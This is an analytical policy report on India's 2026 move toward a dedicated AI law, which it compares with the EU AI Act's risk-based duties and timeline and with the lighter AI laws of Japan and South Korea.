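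Later that month, Krishnan gave a further reason, saying that the United States, which had been the most vocal opponent of AI regulation, was now regulating access to certain frontier models, the most capable systems. IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026) reports that he wanted guardrails that AI platforms "must follow" and expected the work to "take some time". India had also exchanged views on regulation with the European Union and with Pax Silica, a US-led initiative.

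On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. He called safety "the most important point", and deepfakes would be a key concern, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). He also said that legislation alone could not govern AI and that industry would have to take the main responsibility for dealing with its risks. Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month* also lists psychological risks among the topics. It is unclear from these reports whether the paper would propose a general AI act, a narrower law on safety and deepfakes, or new powers for existing regulators.

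On 23 October, Vaishnaw was firmer about the need for a law, saying that the risks had crossed a threshold at which India should legislate, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). He named banking, insurance and manufacturing among the sectors adopting AI rapidly but set out no duties for them. The consultation paper was now due in the "coming weeks", a vaguer date than before. EconoTimes observed that he did not say what had prompted the change.

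The original deadline passed on 8 November without a paper. On 6 December Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the ministry's explanation and linked the delay to global concerns about AI and encryption. A short delay to take account of new capabilities is reasonable, but a general policy of waiting for them could postpone the paper indefinitely, because models will keep advancing. Small errors in a consultation paper also do little harm, since its purpose is to invite corrections.

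### Reversal or review?

Azdhan (2026), in *Ashwini Vaishnaw calls for a new AI Law*, described the June interview as a reversal of both MeitY's position and Vaishnaw's 2023 reply to Parliament. The timing supports this description, since the interview came seven months after the guidelines and less than six months after the government had repeated the guidelines' conclusion to Parliament. The ministry was also discussing a new law while much of the work the action plan put first was unfinished.

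The officials' reasons also differ from those the guidelines had led people to expect. The committee wanted policymakers to act on Indian evidence of harm. In their public remarks, Vaishnaw and Krishnan cited the age of the IT Act, new threats and changing attitudes abroad. They did not cite findings from an incident database or a national risk assessment. The committee had already complained about the age of the IT Act in November 2025 and concluded that an amendment would be enough.

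The committee said only that India did not need a separate law "at this stage". Krishnan presented the change as consistent with this, saying that he and the minister had always intended to look at regulation "when the time is right". Vaishnaw still says that a law will not be enough without technical measures. IAPP interpreted Krishnan's statement as a test of whether India's existing, largely technology-neutral laws can deal with the particular risks of AI. The committee had called a similar review urgent.

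The government has changed its position on whether India needs a separate AI law. The guidelines allowed for that, but the government has not given the reasoning that was supposed to justify the change. If the consultation paper identifies which harms existing laws fail to reach and explains why amending those laws would not be enough, it will look like the review the committee asked for, though a hurried one. If the paper assumes that AI needs a law and covers only what that law should contain, the change will be better described as a reversal.

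## The contrast with the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a binding regulation that sets duties for AI systems according to the risk they pose. The committee that drafted the *India AI Governance Guidelines* never argued against the act, although commentators often present India's approach as a rejection of it. The main text mentions the EU only as a jurisdiction that allows text and data mining. An annexed table of thirteen jurisdictions describes the act neutrally in one row.

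Indian officials have drawn the contrast with the EU mostly in speeches and interviews. In March 2025 Abhishek Singh, the MeitY official who later joined the committee, told an advertising conference that "we don't subscribe to the EU's view of regulating AI through legislation", at least "at this stage". He expected such a law to raise compliance costs and hinder startups and researchers, according to Manifest Media's *For AI in India, we don't feel the need for stringent regulations* (2025). According to Outlook Business' *India Bets on Innovation Over Regulation in AI*, Vaishnaw said in September that when regulation and innovation conflict, "we consciously tilt towards innovation", which he called "very different from Europe".

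After the guidelines came out, Mohanty told the broadcaster DW that the EU imposes "strict, rule-based obligations", while India "favors self-regulation and voluntary measures" (Murali Krishnan, *India charts its own course on AI regulation*, 2025). In *India's New AI Guidelines*, Bhattacharjee described India's approach as a "third path" between European rigour and fragmented American oversight.

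### How the two approaches differ

| | EU AI Act | India's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding across the EU, and on foreign firms that sell AI systems there | Advisory, though firms must still obey existing laws |
| What they cover | Uses of AI, sorted into four levels of risk, and general-purpose models | Applications of AI, supervised sector by sector |
| When duties begin | Before sale for high-risk systems, with further duties afterwards | Mainly after a system causes harm or breaks an existing law |
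| Who enforces them | National authorities, and the European Commission's AI Office for general-purpose models | Ministries and sectoral regulators, using their existing powers |
| Largest fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover | None under the guidelines, though existing laws have their own penalties |

The EU reserves its largest fine for banned practices, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026). Breaches of the duties for high-risk systems carry a lower maximum of €15 million or 3% of turnover.

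The EU and Indian approaches to risk are closer than Mohanty's description suggests. The EU bans nine practices, including social scoring, and puts its heaviest duties on listed high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. Some other systems, such as chatbots, must meet disclosure rules, and the act leaves the rest largely alone. The European Commission's *AI Act* page says that most AI systems pose little or no risk. The Indian committee also wanted a risk classification and wrote that high-risk applications in fields such as health and finance may need additional safeguards. The difference is that an EU company breaks the law if it ignores the safeguards for its system's level of risk.

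The committee also wrote that India would govern applications and "not regulate the underlying technology itself". This differs only partly from the EU's approach, because the EU's risk levels mostly depend on how people use a system. The same text-sorting program can be unregulated in an email filter and high-risk in a recruitment tool.

General-purpose models are the exception. Their developers must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks and report serious incidents. If a flaw in one model affected banks, hospitals and schools, the EU's AI Office could deal directly with the developer. In India, a banking regulator could act against the banks, but it would have much less power over the company that built the model.

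Singh's account of when AI tools would be checked was closer to the EU's approach than the guidelines were, because the guidelines discourage mandatory approvals. He compared AI to cars, which need certification, and said regulators would evaluate tools in high-risk areas such as healthcare "before deployment". For most of the high-risk uses on its list, however, the EU requires the maker to assess its own system and take legal responsibility for the result, without needing government approval.

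The contrast also matters less to Indian companies that export to the EU. A Bengaluru firm that sells hiring software to a German employer has to comply with the EU AI Act, whatever India decides.

### A CV-screening tool under EU law

The European Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use under the EU AI Act. If a company sells software that reads CVs and ranks candidates, and an employer uses it to fill a job, both the seller and the employer will therefore have duties from 2 December 2027.

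The maker, which the act calls the provider, has most of the work to do before it sells the tool. It must:

- identify the risks to applicants and reduce them, and keep doing so for as long as the tool is in use
- check that its training data are suitable and look for biases that could lead to discrimination
- write technical documentation and instructions, and build the tool so that it keeps logs and a person can oversee it
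- test its accuracy, robustness and security
- assess whether the tool meets the act's requirements, sign a declaration that it does and register it in an EU database

After the sale, it must monitor how the tool performs and report serious incidents to the authorities.

The employer, or deployer, has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the tool, and keep the logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the tool's role in the decision.

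An employer can also take on the maker's duties if it rebrands a high-risk system, substantially modifies it or converts another system to a high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs could therefore become responsible for the documentation and testing.

The Act makes a large exception for older products. If the maker put the tool on the market before December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only once the maker significantly changes the tool's design. However, since February 2025 the EU has banned most systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, and the Commission's guidance extends the ban to recruitment.

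India's guidelines recommend the same voluntary measures to the software's maker and the employer, such as transparency reports and tools that detect bias. Neither has to tell the applicant about the software, and existing statutes prohibit only some kinds of discrimination against her.

The EU AI Act would help the applicant find out what happened but would not give her compensation. She would rely mainly on discrimination law for that. EU countries must prohibit employers from discriminating by religion, age or sexual orientation, as well as by sex, race and disability. Much of her advantage over an applicant in India therefore comes from laws that are not specific to AI, so India could not provide the same protection by copying the AI Act alone.

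### Where the EU AI Act stands

The Commission proposed changes to the act on 19 November 2025, two weeks after India released its guidelines. The resulting law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, passed in mid-2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists the current dates:

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
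| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, and marking of AI-generated content by certain older systems |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring (originally August 2026) |
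| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products (originally August 2027) |

The EU postponed the high-risk duties partly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. Without one, it has to work out for itself, for example, what adequate bias testing involves. The two standards bodies missed their deadlines in April and August 2025. The first official standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, came out only in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

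The omnibus changed the act's dates more than its substance. The duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight stayed the same for the listed high-risk uses, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The omnibus also simplified some obligations for smaller organisations, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

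The EU's delay partly supports the Indian committee's position. The EU set deadlines for detailed duties before the standards companies needed to comply were ready, and India avoided that mistake by waiting. But the EU kept its law's main duties and added a ban, so its experience is a better argument for preparing standards early than for having no law.

The EU's timetable also complicates India's plan to learn from other countries. In December 2025 MeitY's S. Krishnan said India would regulate if necessary "based on our understanding of how such legislation has worked in other jurisdictions", according to CSIS's *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan* (2025). By July 2026 India was drawing on the EU's experience in developing its own framework, IANS reported. India can already study the EU's bans and its rules for general-purpose models, but it won't be able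 to study how the high-risk duties work in practice until 2028. If Parliament passes an AI law in 2027, it will have to decide how to regulate hiring and lending software without that evidence.

### Does an EU-style law slow innovation?

Yash Shah, co-founder of the software company Momentum91, compared the EU's approach to airport security and India's to the quicker checks on a metro. Shah said in Murali Krishnan's article that a financial startup in Bengaluru could launch an AI model for assessing borrowers faster than under the EU's rules.

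He is probably right about the period after December 2027, when the EU's high-risk duties will apply to credit scoring, but until then a European startup does not have to meet them either. The Indian startup may also have less freedom than he suggests, since the Reserve Bank's 2022 guidelines on digital lending require transparency, consent and accountability in automated decisions. Shah added that an Indian education company does not have to go through layers of compliance before testing a product. However, the EU AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, although real-world trials have their own rules.

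According to Mills, the Commission estimates that complying with the act will add between €23,850 and €40,400 per system to the cost of certain high-risk systems. At the higher figure, compliance for one system would take about 8% of annual revenue for a startup that brings in €500,000, compared with less than 0.1% for a company that brings in €50 million. The committee's worry about young companies therefore has some basis, at least for those that build high-risk systems. But these are forecasts, and actual costs will depend heavily on standards that mostly do not exist yet.

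Research on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began applying in 2018, offers an indirect comparison. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019 and found that the GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

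These large effects suggest that a broad digital law can discourage small developers, but they are a poor guide to the size of the AI Act's effect. The GDPR applied to almost any app that handled Europeans' personal data, while the AI Act puts its heaviest duties on a minority of systems. Counting apps also gives the loss of a careless product the same weight as the loss of a useful one, and it leaves out any privacy gains for users.

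The AI Act is also a poor explanation for Europe's lag behind the United States in AI. Well before the act existed, American companies had more venture capital, more computing power and a large home market with one main language. The act's high-risk duties have not started, so the cost of complying with them cannot explain the gap, although some investors may have held back in anticipation.

India's own obstacles are similar. S. Krishnan said in a CSIS interview that the biggest challenges for AI in India were computing infrastructure, models that reflect Indian languages and culture, and usable data. His answer suggests that avoiding a law will leave the largest problems unsolved. It does not show that a law would be harmless, because India had no AI law that he could have named as an obstacle.

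After December 2027, researchers could run a better test by comparing investment in European hiring software with investment in European AI products that are not high-risk. The companies that make these products draw on the same capital, computing power and market, so if investment fell only in hiring software, the law would be a likely cause.

### Dedicated laws in Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea both have dedicated AI laws that are much lighter than the EU's. Japan's 2025 act took full effect that September. It set up a central body for AI strategy, relies on non-binding guidelines, and contains no fines. The government can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and advise the companies responsible, but it can punish them only under other laws.

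This is close to what India already has. The Indian government created its coordinating group and adopted voluntary guidelines without an act of Parliament. A Japanese-style law would give these arrangements a firmer legal basis, but on its own it would do little to help an applicant rejected by software.

South Korea's Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, goes further. In its table, the Indian committee describes the Act as a risk-based law that focuses on "high-impact" systems and on transparency in generative AI, with moderate enforcement through fines. Companies that provide systems for high-impact uses, such as hiring and loan screening, must manage the risks, arrange human oversight and be able to explain results as far as technically possible.

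The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which a large company could easily afford. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so the law's first months can provide little evidence of whether fines of that size change how companies behave.

India could also combine parts of these models. In *From Guidelines to Law*, Pattanaik (2026) argues that the content of an Indian law matters more than whether one passes. He wants India to borrow the EU's risk-based design, learn from the EU's mistakes and hold the state to the same standard as business. For the CV-screening tool, that could mean a short list of high-risk uses like South Korea's. The duties would begin only once the standards were ready, and they would also apply when a government department is hiring.
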